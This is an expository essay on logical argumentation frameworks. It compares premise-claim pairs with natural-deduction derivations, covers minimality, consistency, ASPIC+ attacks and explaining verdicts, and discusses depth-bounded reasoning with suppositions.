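A system may not need to exclude redundant arguments in advance if they do not harm its conclusions. In *On Minimality and Consistency Tolerance in Logical Argumentation Frameworks*, Arieli and Strasser (2020) start from a permissive definition, under which any finite set of premises that entails a claim forms an argument for it. They then ask which attacks preserve the results of the stricter definition.

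For minimality, they place two conditions on attacks. If an argument attacks another, any version of the attacker with the same claim and fewer premises must attack it too. If an argument is open to an attack, any version of it with the same claim and more premises must be open to the same attack. Under these conditions, adding unneeded premises never helps an argument. The longer version attacks nothing that the shorter one doesn't, and it has more premises that can be attacked, as the fork showed. If a defensible position includes the longer version, it can include the shorter one as well.

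Arieli and Strasser prove that the full framework and the one with only minimal arguments then support the same conclusions under four standards for acceptance. Two are the cautious and bolder standards from the drug dispute, which researchers call grounded and stable. The others are complete, which accepts any admissible set that contains every argument it defends, and preferred, which accepts the largest admissible sets.

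Results from 2026 add a further standard to this list but show that the equivalence fails for semi-stable, stage and eager semantics. Semi-stable and stage semantics compare positions by the arguments each one accepts or attacks, and eager semantics builds on the semi-stable choice. Padded arguments count in this comparison, so they can change which positions qualify under any of these three standards.

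Inconsistent premises need a different treatment because in classical logic any conclusion follows from them. Arieli and Strasser handle arguments from such premises with an attack called Consistency Undercut, in which an argument without premises concludes that the other argument's premises cannot all be true. A system with this attack can admit inconsistent arguments and still reach the same results as one that excludes them, under the four standards above and for admissible sets.

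The proof requires that nothing can attack an argument without premises. Arieli and Strasser illustrate why with two premises, a contradiction and an unrelated statement s. The contradiction implies that s is false, which gives an argument against s. Consistency Undercut should defeat that argument, but if the contradiction can attack the undercutting argument in return, the grounded standard accepts nothing, not even s. Removing the inconsistent arguments in advance would have kept s acceptable. Some non-classical logics cannot use Consistency Undercut, because it needs an attacking argument without premises. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, for example, no statement follows from an empty set of premises, so no such argument exists.

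Dropping the checks makes arguments easier to build and verify, but it leaves padded arguments in the system, where users may see them. A designer could therefore use the permissive definition for the calculation and search for minimal versions of only the arguments that the system displays. The search may still be slow, but the system would run it for a handful of arguments instead of thousands.

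### Whether removing redundancy helps the reader

These results concern formal systems and do not measure what readers understand, but they do support one practical benefit. If an argument needs all its premises, a recipient who knows that one of them is false can conclude that the argument fails. Without that guarantee, a defence lawyer might work to discredit the shop's log and then find that the prosecution never needed it.

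A minimal argument can still include premises that a reader does not need at the start. A minimal argument that John is old must include the premises that he is a man and that he is not Tibetan, because under the rule the claim does not follow without them. Bench-Capon and colleagues moved these same premises out of the opening sentence to help the reader. The 1991 method selects premises by what people already take for granted, and minimality does not depend on that.

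Minimality can also separate reasons that readers would like to see together. Arieli and Strasser give the example of the claim "p or q" where both p and q are true. An argument that cites both is not minimal, so the stricter definition replaces it with two arguments, one from each premise. Suppose a tenant may leave if the flat is damp or the heating is broken, and both are true. The two arguments together contain everything in the combined one, and if the landlord repairs the heating, the argument from damp still holds. But the tenant would surely mention both problems in one letter, and a landlord who saw only one argument would underestimate the tenant's case.

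The same choice arises when a system explains a verdict on several arguments. *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) applies the three notions in its title to explanations of whether and why a system can accept an argument or claim. In the lasagna debate, the argument that you may have a fork after all is necessary, because nothing else defends eating against the objection. If a friend added that you could wash your hands in a stream, either reply would be sufficient and neither would be necessary. The shortest explanation would include only one of them, perhaps chosen arbitrarily, and a reader who doubted that reply would not learn about the other.

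A premise that a claim does not need may also answer an objection in advance. If a witness says she saw the suspect at the station and was wearing her glasses, the glasses are not needed to conclude that the suspect was there, but they matter if somebody questions her eyesight. Arieli and Strasser describe a formal counterpart in logics that tolerate some contradictions. Under one form of attack in these logics, an argument for a statement can defeat an argument for its negation only if the attacking argument's support includes the assumption that the statement is consistent. The claim does not depend on that assumption, so a minimality check would remove it, and the argument could no longer attack. They note that a minimal argument can make the same attack if the assumption is added to its claim, provided the logic has a suitable "and".

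Sudoku shows that brevity can make reasoning harder. In a minimal puzzle, removing any clue would allow more than one solution. Printing a few more digits from the solution adds nothing logically, since they already follow from the clues, but it makes the puzzle easier and shortens the reasoning behind each remaining digit. Mathematicians state lemmas for the same reason. A test for minimal support would remove the extra digits as redundant and leave the reader to work them out.

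## Arguments with and without their proof steps

A premise-claim pair records only an argument's premises and final claim, so it leaves out any lemmas, which are intermediate conclusions. *Computational Argumentation*, a course reader (Prakken, 2025), describes an argument as corresponding to either a tentative proof or the existence of such a proof. An argument recorded as a derivation includes the steps of that proof, while a premise-claim pair indicates only that the proof exists.

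### The premise-claim pair

In *Logical Argumentation*, Besnard and Hunter (2008) start with a set Δ of statements, some of which may contradict each other. An argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where α is the claim and Φ is a subset of Δ that supports it. Φ must be consistent and entail α, and no proper subset of Φ may entail α. This is the standard definition, and D'Agostino and Modgil object to the amount of computation it requires.

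Besnard and Hunter recognise that an argument includes a method of inference as well as its reasons and its claim. The method can be analogy, causal reasoning or induction, but they consider only deductive arguments, in which it is always entailment in classical logic. Because the method is always the same, they leave it out and write an argument as a pair of reasons and claim. The tutorial *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* uses the same kind of pair with other logics, including logics for time and for conditional statements.

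This is a good reason not to write "by classical logic" next to every argument, but a weaker reason to leave out the proof. When premises entail a claim, there are usually many ways to prove it, and two proofs in the same logic, from the same premises to the same claim, can have no intermediate conclusion in common.

A reader does learn more from the pair than from many everyday arguments. In one of Besnard and Hunter's examples, somebody says that Chemnitz can't host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. The speaker leaves out the premise that a small city is not a major city, but the formal argument has to include it because the claim does not follow in classical logic without it.

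The ban on unneeded premises is also meant to help the reader. From the premises "I am retiring" and "if I retire, I must quit my job", it follows that I must quit my job. The ban rules out adding "I like paprika" to these premises, even though the claim would still follow. Besnard and Hunter explain that an argument should make the connection between the reasons and the claim explicit, and that irrelevant reasons would obscure it. They pursue this aim only through the choice of premises, so the reader still has to work out how the premises lead to the claim.

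### An argument as a natural-deduction tree

In *On Explanation of Propositional Logic-based Argumentation System* (2021), Racharak and Tojo proposed making the proof itself the argument. They had found that existing methods for building logical arguments did not present the content in a form untrained users could understand. In their framework, an argument is a natural-deduction tree with the claim at the bottom and the premises at the top. The premises must not also prove the negation of the claim, which excludes inconsistent premises.

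The logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced natural deduction in the 1930s because he wanted a formalism "as close as possible to actual reasoning". It has rules for introducing words such as "and" and "if", and rules for using statements that contain them. Racharak and Tojo's main example needs only two rules:

- From "φ and ψ", infer φ or infer ψ.
- From "if φ then ψ" together with φ, infer ψ.

The example is about whether a patient should avoid steroids. It has three premises, which Racharak and Tojo write with the letters a, b and c:

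- c ∧ b: you plan to visit Africa and must get the hepatitis B vaccine.
- c → b: if you plan to visit Africa, you must get the vaccine.
- b → a: if you must get the vaccine, you should avoid steroids.

The short route to a takes b directly from the first premise. In its tree, a stands at the bottom with b → a and b above it, and c ∧ b stands above b. Racharak and Tojo read the tree from top to bottom and write a sentence for each premise and each step. With words in place of the letters, the result is:

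1. You plan to visit Africa and must get the vaccine (premise).
2. So you must get the vaccine (from 1).
3. If you must get the vaccine, you should avoid steroids (premise).
4. So you should avoid steroids (from 2 and 3).

The long route takes c from the first premise instead, and uses the second premise to reach b:

1. You plan to visit Africa and must get the vaccine (premise).
2. So you plan to visit Africa (from 1).
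3. If you plan to visit Africa, you must get the vaccine (premise).
4. So you must get the vaccine (from 2 and 3).
5. If you must get the vaccine, you should avoid steroids (premise).
6. So you should avoid steroids (from 4 and 5).

### Two routes behind one pair

Now suppose a system records only that all three premises together support a:

⟨{b → a, c → b, c ∧ b}, a⟩

The premises entail the claim, and either route proves it, though the short route leaves one premise unused. Nobody can tell from this pair which route the system followed, or whether it followed a third.

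Under Besnard and Hunter's stricter definition, the pair would not be an argument, because a follows without c → b. This removes the ambiguity in this example, but it leaves only the pair for the short route, with no way to record the long one. Racharak and Tojo don't require minimal support, and they list under each tree only the premises it uses. Their notation therefore gives the short route two premises and the long route three, so a reader could tell them apart even without the trees.

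That works only because one route uses an extra premise. In the tenant example, the file might instead contain two sentences. The first says that the flat is damp and the heating is broken, and the second says that a tenant may leave if the flat is damp and may also leave if the heating is broken. The claim needs both sentences, so the pair passes even the minimality test. Yet there are two proofs, one that uses the damp and one that uses the heating. If the landlord repairs the heating, the first sentence becomes false and the argument loses a premise. From the pair alone, the tenant seems to have no case left. The derivation from the damp shows that the argument never used the part about the heating, so the tenant only has to restate the premise without it.

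The routes in the medical example would also persuade different people. A patient who asks why she needs the vaccine gets no answer from the short route, which assumes that she needs it. The long route gives her a reason, and it uses the first premise only to establish that she plans to visit Africa, which she already knows. Racharak and Tojo call the argument with fewer premises "more concise" and leave the longer one out of the set of arguments they evaluate because, they point out, any objection to the concise argument also applies to the longer one. Leaving it out does not affect the verdict, but it removes the argument that answers this patient's question.

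Their system also keeps only one argument, chosen arbitrarily, when several have the same premises and logically equivalent claims but different proof steps. The tenant would therefore see the argument from damp or the argument from heating, but not both, and might not see the more useful one. Racharak and Tojo define an argument as a proof, but their calculation treats proofs with the same premises and claim as interchangeable.

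### Why natural deduction and not another proof method

Earlier researchers generated arguments by resolution, which proves a claim by refuting its denial. To prove q from p and "if p then q", a resolution program rewrites the second premise as "not p or q" and adds the denial of the claim, "not q". It then combines p with "not p or q" to get q, which contradicts "not q". The proof is sound, but a reader has to work with an unfamiliar version of the premise and suppose that the claim is false. Racharak and Tojo think that explanations based on such proofs contain more information than the reader needs.

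They also object to the layout of the other methods. They want the premises at the top and the claim at the bottom, but a tableau proof begins with the goal on the top line. They allow that Gentzen's sequent calculus may be the most polished style of deduction, but say its proofs are hard to display because each line is a "long and messy" sequence of formulas. Hilbert-style proofs require many logical axioms in the middle of the tree.

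These objections are plausible, but they are based on how the proofs look. Racharak and Tojo did not test any of the methods on readers. Instead, they compare their explanations with findings from psychology and the social sciences, which suggest that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another and expect one or two selected causes rather than a complete list. But they match these findings to the system's other form of explanation, a debate in which a proponent and an opponent put forward whole arguments. The debate provides a contrast because the proponent has to answer opposing arguments, and it allows selection because a system can show a single branch. Neither feature depends on natural deduction. Bench-Capon's early dialogues followed natural-deduction proofs, and he found the dialogues stilted.

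The proofs that Racharak and Tojo turn into sentences are also unusually easy, since they use only the two rules above. Their second example needs a harder proof. Two people agree that anyone who plans to visit Africa must get the vaccine. One adds that you plan to go, and the other adds that you need not get the vaccine. The second person can argue that you don't plan to go, but the natural-deduction proof starts from the supposition that you do. It follows that you must get the vaccine, which contradicts the second person's belief, so the supposition is false. The supposition appears at the top of the tree, like a premise, but a later step cancels it. If a program introduced it with the words it uses for premises, "it is assumed that", readers would think the second person believed the opposite of what she was arguing.

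### What readers can do with the steps

A reader can check a written-out step without looking at the rest of the proof. In the long route, sentence 4 depends only on sentences 2 and 3, and a reader can see that it follows from them before deciding whether to believe either. A reader who has only the premise-claim pair must find a proof before checking it. Finding one is easy with three premises but may be hard with twenty.

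The steps also help people locate a disagreement. Suppose the patient had the vaccine years ago and doesn't need it again. She can point to sentence 3, the rule about visitors to Africa, as the source of the mistake, so her doctor knows what they have to discuss. She doesn't dispute sentence 2, and she may accept the warning about steroids in sentence 5, which doesn't apply to her.

A derivation also shows how the argument uses each premise, including any that the claim doesn't need. Racharak and Tojo maintain that their trees contain only relevant premises because the program builds them backwards from the claim. But natural deduction allows a detour in which someone joins "I like paprika" to "I must quit my job" with "and", then takes the second part out again. Both steps are valid, and "I like paprika" is now a premise. A designer can ban such detours by restricting the form of the proofs.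 If one remains, a reader can see in the tree that the irrelevant premise was added and then dropped, whereas the pair lists the premise without showing how it was used.

Checking one step at a time has limits. In another of Besnard and Hunter's examples, Quiniou and Robin disagree about whether a man named Slaney visited St-Malo on a particular day. One premise is the negation of "if Robin is right, Quiniou is right too". Another is the negation of "if Slaney was there, Robin is right". In classical logic, the first implies that Robin is right and the second that she is wrong, so together they entail any conclusion, including that the narrator is the Pope. Besnard and Hunter exclude this argument because its premises are inconsistent, but a system with a more permissive definition of an argument might display it.

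On its own, the pair would baffle a reader, since neither premise mentions the Pope. The derivation at least contains a contradiction that the reader can find. But each step follows a rule of classical logic, so a reader who checked them one at a time would accept them all. To see the problem, the reader has to notice that the proof includes both that Robin is right and that Robin is wrong.

### When the steps make no difference to the verdict

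Some designers may reply that the steps don't affect which arguments win, which is true of the systems described so far. Besnard and Hunter, like Racharak and Tojo, allow one argument to attack another only by contradicting its premises. If two proofs have the same premises and the same claim, they attack and are attacked by the same arguments. They therefore have the same status under Dung's standards for accepting arguments.

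ASPIC+ allows a designer to make every valid inference its own rule, in which case the deductive part of an argument never has to be longer than one step. Modgil and Prakken call this method crude in their survey of the framework, *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, but it produces a working system.

In such systems, the steps are useful only to whoever reads or checks the argument. A designer could calculate the verdicts with pairs and construct derivations only for the arguments that users ask to see. Those derivations might not be faithful in the strict sense, since the program may have found the claim by resolution and then displayed a natural-deduction proof. The mismatch matters less than usual with deductive arguments, because a reader can check that the displayed proof is valid whatever its origin. It still matters to anyone who wants to know what the program did, such as a programmer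 looking for a fault.

### When an argument can be attacked at a step

The reply fails once some rules have exceptions. ASPIC+ distinguishes strict rules, whose conclusion must be true if their conditions are, from defeasible rules, whose conditions only create a presumption in favour of the conclusion. One argument can then attack another in three ways:

- Undermining contradicts a premise, unless the system treats that premise as certain.
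- Rebutting contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step, which may be the final claim or an intermediate conclusion.
- Undercutting denies that a defeasible rule applies in this case.

To make undercutting possible, ASPIC+ gives defeasible rules names that other rules can mention. An exercise in lecture slides by Vesic and Doder (2024), in *Argumentation theory*, has two facts, that something is a bird and that it is a penguin, and three defeasible rules:

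- r1: if it is a bird, it flies.
- r2: if it is a penguin, it does not fly.
- r3: if it is a penguin, r1 does not apply.

The arguments from r1 and r2 rebut each other. The argument from r3 undercuts the one from r1, and nothing attacks it in return. Even the cautious standard therefore accepts that r1 does not apply and that the penguin does not fly.

Suppose a programmer adds two more rules, that birds have wings and that things with wings fly. There are now two arguments with the same premise-claim pair, "bird" and "flies". The system rejects the direct argument because r3 still undercuts it, but r3 doesn't undercut the argument through wings, which doesn't use r1. If neither is stronger, the argument through wings and the one from r2 rebut each other, and the cautious standard accepts neither. A system that stored only the premise-claim pair could not give it a verdict, because the verdict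 depends on the steps.

Attacks on an intermediate conclusion need the steps for a similar reason. Modgil and Prakken begin their survey with a dispute about John, who was supposedly in Holland Park one morning and therefore in London. Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which attacks the premise that John was in the park. We might reply that we went jogging there and saw him, which turns the attacked premise into an intermediate conclusion. Jan's argument can now attack only this conclusion, "John was in Holland Park", which the premise-claim pair omits. Jan doesn't dispute our premises, that we seemed to see John and that Holland Park is in London, and his argument can't directly attack the claim that John was in London because that follows by a strict rule.

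Next we learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning and that Jan is his friend. This gives Jan a reason to lie, which undercuts the step from what a witness says to what is true. It doesn't contradict what Jan said or prove that John was somewhere else.

Modgil and Prakken later divide such testimony into smaller steps. Bob says he remembers seeing John in the park. The first step concludes that Bob does remember this, the second that he saw John there, and the third that John was there. Each step can fail for its own reasons. Bob has since seen newspaper reports of the robbery with a picture of John, which may have distorted his memory. This undercuts the second step but casts no doubt on Bob's honesty, while the objection to Jan concerns the first step of his testimony. Given both objections, the system accepts neither man's account. A lawyer who can see the steps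 knows that Bob needs evidence to support his memory and that a character reference would not help.

A system that allows attacks only on premises can still express these attacks. According to Modgil and Prakken, other researchers have shown how to translate a special case of ASPIC+, without preferences between arguments, into assumption-based argumentation. The translation turns "birds fly" into a strict rule with two extra conditions, that the rule applies and that nothing shows the opposite. Both are assumptions that another argument can attack. The translation still records every defeasible step, but in the argument's support, so a long chain of such steps produces a long list of assumptions. Modgil and Prakken think that having both strict and defeasible rules can make the representation more compact and natural.

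### Explaining a verdict along the chain of inferences

Proof steps can also make a verdict easier to explain. In *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, Prakken (2013) discusses a claim against a doctor. The patient was injured during an appendix operation, and the doctor must pay compensation if negligence caused the injury. Injuring a patient in an operation that is not risky counts as negligence. Appendix operations are generally not risky, but operations on patients with bad circulation generally are. One medical test indicates that this patient has bad circulation, and another indicates the opposite.

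This looks like a dispute between three arguments: one for compensation, one that the operation was risky, and one that the patient's circulation was fine. ASPIC+ produces ten arguments, because each fact and each intermediate conclusion has its own, and seven attacks between them. The argument that the operation was risky attacks the argument that it was not, and therefore also attacks the arguments for negligence and compensation, which build on the argument that it was not. Only four of the seven attacks have to be settled, and they belong to two disputes, one over whether the operation was risky and one over the patient's circulation. The other three attacks repeat these, though someone looking at the graph might think they had to settle all seven.

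Suppose the argument about bad circulation is stronger than the general argument about appendix operations, but the second test is more reliable than the first. In ASPIC+, a rebuttal succeeds only if its target is not stronger. The second test therefore defeats the first, the argument that the operation was risky fails, and the doctor has to pay. The graph of attacks gives the right answer but a strange explanation, that the argument for compensation survives because the second test defeats its only attacker. Negligence is missing from this explanation because the graph shows attacks but not how one conclusion supports another.

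Prakken's alternative adapts a method from Pollock, which records only direct attacks and determines each argument's status from its parts. The system accepts an argument if and only if it rejects every direct defeater of that argument and accepts the arguments for all the conditions of the argument's last step. It rejects an argument if and only if it accepts a direct defeater or rejects the argument for one of those conditions.

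Applied to the doctor's case, these rules produce an explanation that follows the reasoning:

1. The doctor must pay compensation because the patient suffered an injury and the doctor was negligent. Nothing directly defeats this step.
2. The doctor was negligent because the injury happened in an operation that was not risky. Nothing directly defeats this step either.
3. The operation was not risky because it was an appendix operation. The objection that it was risky fails, because it depends on the patient having bad circulation.
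4. The argument that the patient had bad circulation fails because the more reliable test indicates the opposite.

A doctor who wants to contest the decision can see that they should start with the second test. Prakken calls such explanations only "arguably" more natural, and he did not try them on readers. But he proves that the method always gives the same verdicts as the usual one, so a designer can choose it for its explanations without changing the results. If the system also uses this method to calculate its verdicts, the explanation is faithful, because it repeats the steps the program took.

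Prakken also examines an earlier proposal, partly by Bench-Capon, that treats each rule as a separate argument. A special "why?" move can challenge any condition of a rule, and another rule or a fact can answer the challenge. The system accepts a rule if its conditions can be derived in some acceptable way, but it doesn't tie the rule to any particular derivation. In Prakken's abstract example, the final rule's condition has two derivations, one from an undisputed fact and one from a presumption that a stronger presumption defeats.

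Suppose the final rule is that a suspect who was at the station could have caught the nine o'clock train. A camera recording shows her at the station. A ticket seller also says she was there, but the system contains a reason to distrust the ticket seller. If arguments are single rules, the system accepts the final rule. ASPIC+ instead produces two arguments that end with this rule, and it accepts the one based on the recording but rejects the one based on the ticket seller's testimony. A reader who saw only that the last step was acceptable would not know that the conclusion depended on the recording, and would have no reason to check the recording's date.

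## Limiting arguments to steps a reader can check

A derivation helps only people who can follow it, and a system can show one only if it has found it. D'Agostino and Modgil therefore ask what argumentation can require of people and programs with limited time and skill at logic. They agree that the proof belongs in the argument, and regard a premise-claim pair as only a schema for an argument. Someone who said that a theorem follows from Euclid's axioms but gave no proof would persuade nobody. D'Agostino and Modgil don't want to rely on recipients to reconstruct the proof.

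### Systems that assume every argument exists

Standard systems based on classical logic calculate their verdicts over all the arguments that a set of statements allows. There are usually infinitely many, and the designers also want to check that each one has consistent and minimal premises. Apart from the computation this takes, D'Agostino and Modgil object that people don't argue this way. People in a debate look for arguments until their position seems defensible, and look again if something new comes up. They don't check in advance that their premises are consistent. If there is a contradiction, an opponent points it out, as Socrates did with the people he questioned.

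Merely leaving some arguments out of a standard system can make it accept a contradiction. D'Agostino and Modgil's example uses letters, but we could read it as a file about a disputed lease:

- p: the lease is genuine.
- p → q: if the lease is genuine, the tenant moved in before March.
- p → ¬q: if the lease is genuine, the tenant did not move in before March.

The file supports one argument that the tenant moved in before March and another that she didn't. These arguments don't attack each other, because in the standard system an attack has to contradict a premise. Only an argument against one of the three statements can resolve the conflict. Suppose the first statement is the least certain. An argument against either of the others would have to rely on it, and would therefore be too weak to succeed. That leaves the argument that combines the second and third statements to conclude that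 the lease is not genuine. A reasoner who misses this argument ends up accepting both that the tenant moved in before March and that she didn't.

### Supposing what the other side believes

D'Agostino and Modgil use the base {a, b, ¬a ∨ ¬b} to illustrate a second problem. A base is the set of statements from which people build arguments. Let a be "Anna was at the meeting", b "Ben was at the meeting", and ¬a ∨ ¬b "at least one of them was away". Any two of these can be true together, but not all three.

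A lawyer says that Anna was at the meeting. Her opponent replies that Ben was there and at least one of the two was away, so Anna wasn't there. In a standard system, the lawyer can answer that Anna was there and at least one of the two was away, so Ben wasn't there, or that both were there, so neither was away. Each answer relies on one of her opponent's premises, so if somebody else challenges that premise, she may have to defend a statement she never believed. Researchers call this the foreign commitment problem.

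The solution is a new form of argument with three parts, (Δ, Γ, α). Δ contains the premises that the speaker holds true, Γ contains the suppositions that the speaker adopts only for the sake of argument, and α is the conclusion. No statement may be in both Δ and Γ, and together they must entail α. The lawyer can now answer with

({a}, {¬a ∨ ¬b}, ¬b)

or in words: "Anna was there. Suppose you're right that at least one of them was away. Then Ben wasn't there." This contradicts her opponent's premise b. Her opponent can attack a in return, but not the supposition, since the lawyer never said it was true.

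Now suppose the opponent concedes that Anna was at the meeting but withdraws nothing. The lawyer can reply with

(∅, {a, b, ¬a ∨ ¬b}, ⊥)

where ⊥ stands for a contradiction. She has shown that her opponent's three statements cannot all be true, without asserting any of them. Nothing can attack this argument, because it has no premises. D'Agostino and Modgil point to the same move in Galileo's dialogue on falling bodies. Simplicio holds, with Aristotle, that heavier bodies fall faster, and Salviati draws a contradiction from Simplicio's own premises.

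Someone who challenges a position may suppose only premises that the position contains, though these may come from several of its arguments. Someone who answers the challenge may suppose only the premises of the challenging argument. An attack normally fails if its target is stronger, but an attack by an argument with no premises of its own always succeeds, because preferring to keep a contradiction would make no sense. Arieli and Strasser's Consistency Undercut serves a similar purpose, but it has no counterpart to the lawyer's first answer, which combines her own premise with a supposition.

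The new form also helps with the lease. A reasoner can accept the two conditional statements, suppose that the lease is genuine, and derive a contradiction, which defeats the claim that it is genuine. The reasoner only has to notice that two conclusions already drawn from the lease conflict, and doesn't have to prove that the lease is a forgery.

### Measuring the depth of a proof

For statements built with "and", "or", "if" and "not", D'Agostino and Modgil use a version of natural deduction in which nearly all the rules work directly on what the reasoner already has. They include the two rules from the steroid example and others such as:

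- From "φ or ψ" and "not φ", infer ψ.
- From "if φ then ψ" and "not ψ", infer "not φ".
- From φ, infer "φ or ψ".

Gentzen's rules for using "or" and introducing "if" require a temporary assumption that a later step cancels. Here only the rule of bivalence does. Every statement is either true or false, so if ψ follows both when we assume φ and when we assume "not φ", then ψ follows without either assumption. Unlike the lawyer's suppositions, these assumptions belong to nobody's position, and the proof drops them once both cases have led to ψ.

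The depth of a proof is the largest number of such assumptions in force at once. A proof at depth 0 never uses the rule of bivalence. A proof at depth 1 may assume φ and then "not φ", and a proof at depth 2 may split each of those two cases again.

Take the premises "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". Let p be "the hearing is on Monday", q "the hearing is on Tuesday" and r "Carla will miss the hearing". At depth 0, the reasoner gets stuck. To use "p or q", it needs to know that one of the two is false. To use "if p then r", it needs p or "not r", and to use "if q then r", it needs q or "not r". It has none of these. The introduction rules can only build longer statements out of the premises, which doesn't help. At depth 1 the proof is short:

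1. Assume p. Then r follows from "if p then r".
2. Assume "not p". Then q follows from "p or q", and r follows from "if q then r".
3. Both cases lead to r, so r follows from the premises alone.

The argument that the lease is not genuine also has depth 1. Assuming that the lease is genuine leads to a contradiction, while assuming that it isn't gives the conclusion immediately. A reasoner limited to depth 0 therefore can't construct the argument that the standard system needed, but it can construct the argument with the supposition, which uses only direct steps.

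An example for depth 2 is a museum with four rules: members enter free on weekdays, members enter free at weekends, non-members enter free on weekdays, and non-members enter free at weekends. To prove that a visitor enters free, we have to assume that she is a member, consider weekdays and weekends separately, and then do the same assuming that she isn't a member.

D'Agostino and Modgil report that for a fixed depth k, a program can decide whether a conclusion follows in time O(n^(k+2)), where n is the number of symbols in the premises and conclusion, counting repetitions. For 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors, this bound is ten thousand at depth 0, a million at depth 1 and a hundred million at depth 2. The bound includes the time needed to find a proof, while the 2010 guidelines limit only the time needed to check one. Every conclusion that follows in classical logic has a proof at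 some depth, but no single depth is enough for all of them.

### What survives the limit

Researchers judge argumentation systems by rationality postulates, conditions that the accepted arguments should satisfy. Most proofs that a system satisfies these postulates assume it has built every possible argument. D'Agostino and Modgil prove versions of the postulates without this assumption.

| Postulate | Usual requirement | Under a depth limit |
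|---|---|---|
| Sub-argument closure | A system that accepts an argument also accepts its premises | Unchanged |
| Direct consistency | No two accepted conclusions contradict each other | Unchanged |
| Indirect consistency | The accepted conclusions do not imply a contradiction | Covers only contradictions that the reasoner can derive |
| Closure under strict rules | The system accepts everything that follows from its accepted conclusions | Covers only arguments that the reasoner has built |
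| Non-interference and crash resistance | Adding unrelated statements neither changes nor wipes out the existing conclusions | Unchanged, given a condition on preferences |

The condition on preferences is that when some premises are jointly contradictory, at least one of them must not outrank the argument that exposes the contradiction. The proofs also require that a reasoner can put forward each premise as an argument, treat any premise as a supposition, and combine two arguments with opposite conclusions into one that ends in a contradiction. Combining them adds a step but no depth, so a reasoner at any depth can do it.

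A system that satisfies only the weaker form of indirect consistency can still accept an inconsistent set of statements. Suppose the minutes of a meeting contain four statements: Anna or Ben was there, at least one of them was away, Anna was there only if Ben was, and Ben was there only if Anna was. These cannot all be true, but showing this requires assuming first that Anna was there and then that she wasn't, which takes depth 1. A system limited to depth 0 has no argument against any of the four, so it accepts them all. The depth limit makes the reasoning easier to follow, but a reader who can reason further than the system may still find that its premises contradict one another.

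Irrelevant premises can cause non-interference to fail. Suppose a system ranks arguments by the average reliability of their premises. An unreliable witness says the shop was closed, and a reliable one says it was open. Adding the well-established fact that Paris is in France to the unreliable witness's argument raises its average, perhaps enough for it to compete with the other argument. D'Agostino and Modgil prevent this by restricting the proof rules to keep out unrelated premises.

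Participants could instead deal with irrelevant premises in the debate itself. In *Extending Dialectical Classical Logic Argumentation with Unrestricted Rebut and Occam Razor Defeats*, D'Agostino and Modgil (2024) let a challenger suppose some of the other side's premises and show that the same conclusion follows without the irrelevant one. They also let someone attack a conclusion without being sure which premise is wrong, which is how people often object in practice. All the postulates still hold, and designers have more freedom in how they rank arguments.

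### Choosing conferences on a limited budget

*A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds* (van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil, 2025) compares the method with preferred subtheories, an established way of reasoning from conflicting statements. This approach starts with a ranking of the statements. A reasoner keeps as many of the top-ranked statements as are consistent, then adds as many as possible from the next rank, and so on. There may be several ways to do this, each giving a different subtheory.

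In one example, a university has £2,000 for conferences, which is not enough for both A and B. This budget limit ranks highest. Next come attending A, attending B, and the fact that anyone who attends both will have no time for C. Attending C ranks lowest. The reasoner can keep A or B but not both, so there are two preferred subtheories. Each includes C, because C is ruled out only if someone attends both A and B, which the university can't afford.

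Under the cautious standard for accepting arguments, a standard argumentation system fails to conclude that attending C is safe. The argument "we are attending A and B, so we can't attend C" attacks the plan to attend C. The obvious reply is that the budget doesn't cover both A and B, but the system requires a reply to contradict a single premise of the attack, and this one doesn't. To contradict "we are attending B", the reply has to include "we are attending A" among its premises. The cautious standard accepts neither A nor B, because neither is ranked above the other, so it doesn't accept the reply either. If the system allows suppositions, the reply becomes "suppose you attend A, as you say; then you can't afford B". Its only premises are about the budget, and the system accepts those, so attending C is safe.

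Van Berkel and colleagues prove that, with unlimited resources, the cautious standard accepts everything in the new system that it accepts in the standard system, and sometimes more. They also prove that whatever it accepts in the new system follows from every preferred subtheory, even when the reasoner's resources are limited. Under the preferred standard, which selects the largest defensible positions, a claim belongs to at least one position exactly when it follows from at least one preferred subtheory. This should make the method easier to use in dialogue, because a participant can defend a claim by answering objections without surveying every argument. The procedures that other researchers have developed for such dialogues still need adapting to suppositions.

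The cautious standard can still miss conclusions that follow from every subtheory. Suppose two finance officers both report that the budget doesn't cover both A and B, but one adds that the conference dinner is free and the other adds that it isn't. If the system stores each report as one statement, the two reports defeat each other, and the system loses even the point on which the officers agree. The system then has no answer to the objection to attending C. Van Berkel and colleagues conjecture that splitting the statements at "and" would solve the problem. In this example, recording separate facts as separate premises would avoid it, and would also let a recipient dispute the claim about the dinner without disputing the one about the budget.

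### Unpacking a compressed argument

A depth limit applies to the whole system, but people often want more detail about only one step. *Unpacking Arguments* (Bench-Capon and Verheij, 2022) returns to a 1995 proposal by Loui and Norman, who treated many one-step arguments as summaries of longer ones. Restoring the missing steps can reveal a weakness that the summary hides.

One example comes from Dutch tort law. One party claims that a certain act created a duty to pay damages. The other party takes this to mean that the act created the duty by breaching a contract, and objects that there was no contract. The first party agrees, but replies that the step it left out was a different one, namely that the act was unlawful. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the original claim, and both parties now know what the claim depends on.

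A summary can also hide a weighing of reasons. In a second version of the dialogue, the other party assumes that the claim rests on the high probability of damage outweighing its mildness, and objects that the damage would have been too mild for that. The first party agrees, but adds that precautions would have been easy, and that this and the high probability together justify the duty to pay.

Bench-Capon and Verheij distinguish unpacking from filling in an unstated premise. Unpacking brings out a further inference, which may itself be doubtful. They also stress that in law the justification has to be right as well as the claim.

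In both dialogues, the opponent has to guess the missing step, and the first party can then name another. We can't tell whether the first party had unlawfulness in mind all along or thought of it after the first justification failed. If an argumentation system stores its derivation, though, a recipient could ask for the step and get the one the program used, so the answer would be faithful. Unpacking a proof still doesn't make it less deep, since the argument about Carla's hearing involves the same two cases whether or not the program displays them.

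### Does depth measure difficulty for people?

D'Agostino and Modgil call the number of nested assumptions a "natural and plausible" measure of how difficult an argument is to construct. This is partly convincing, because someone who reasons by cases has to work out what follows from one assumption, then start again from the opposite assumption without mixing up the two. Each further division adds to what they must keep in mind. But D'Agostino and Modgil support the measure on logical and computational grounds, and neither their paper nor the 2025 extension tests it on people.

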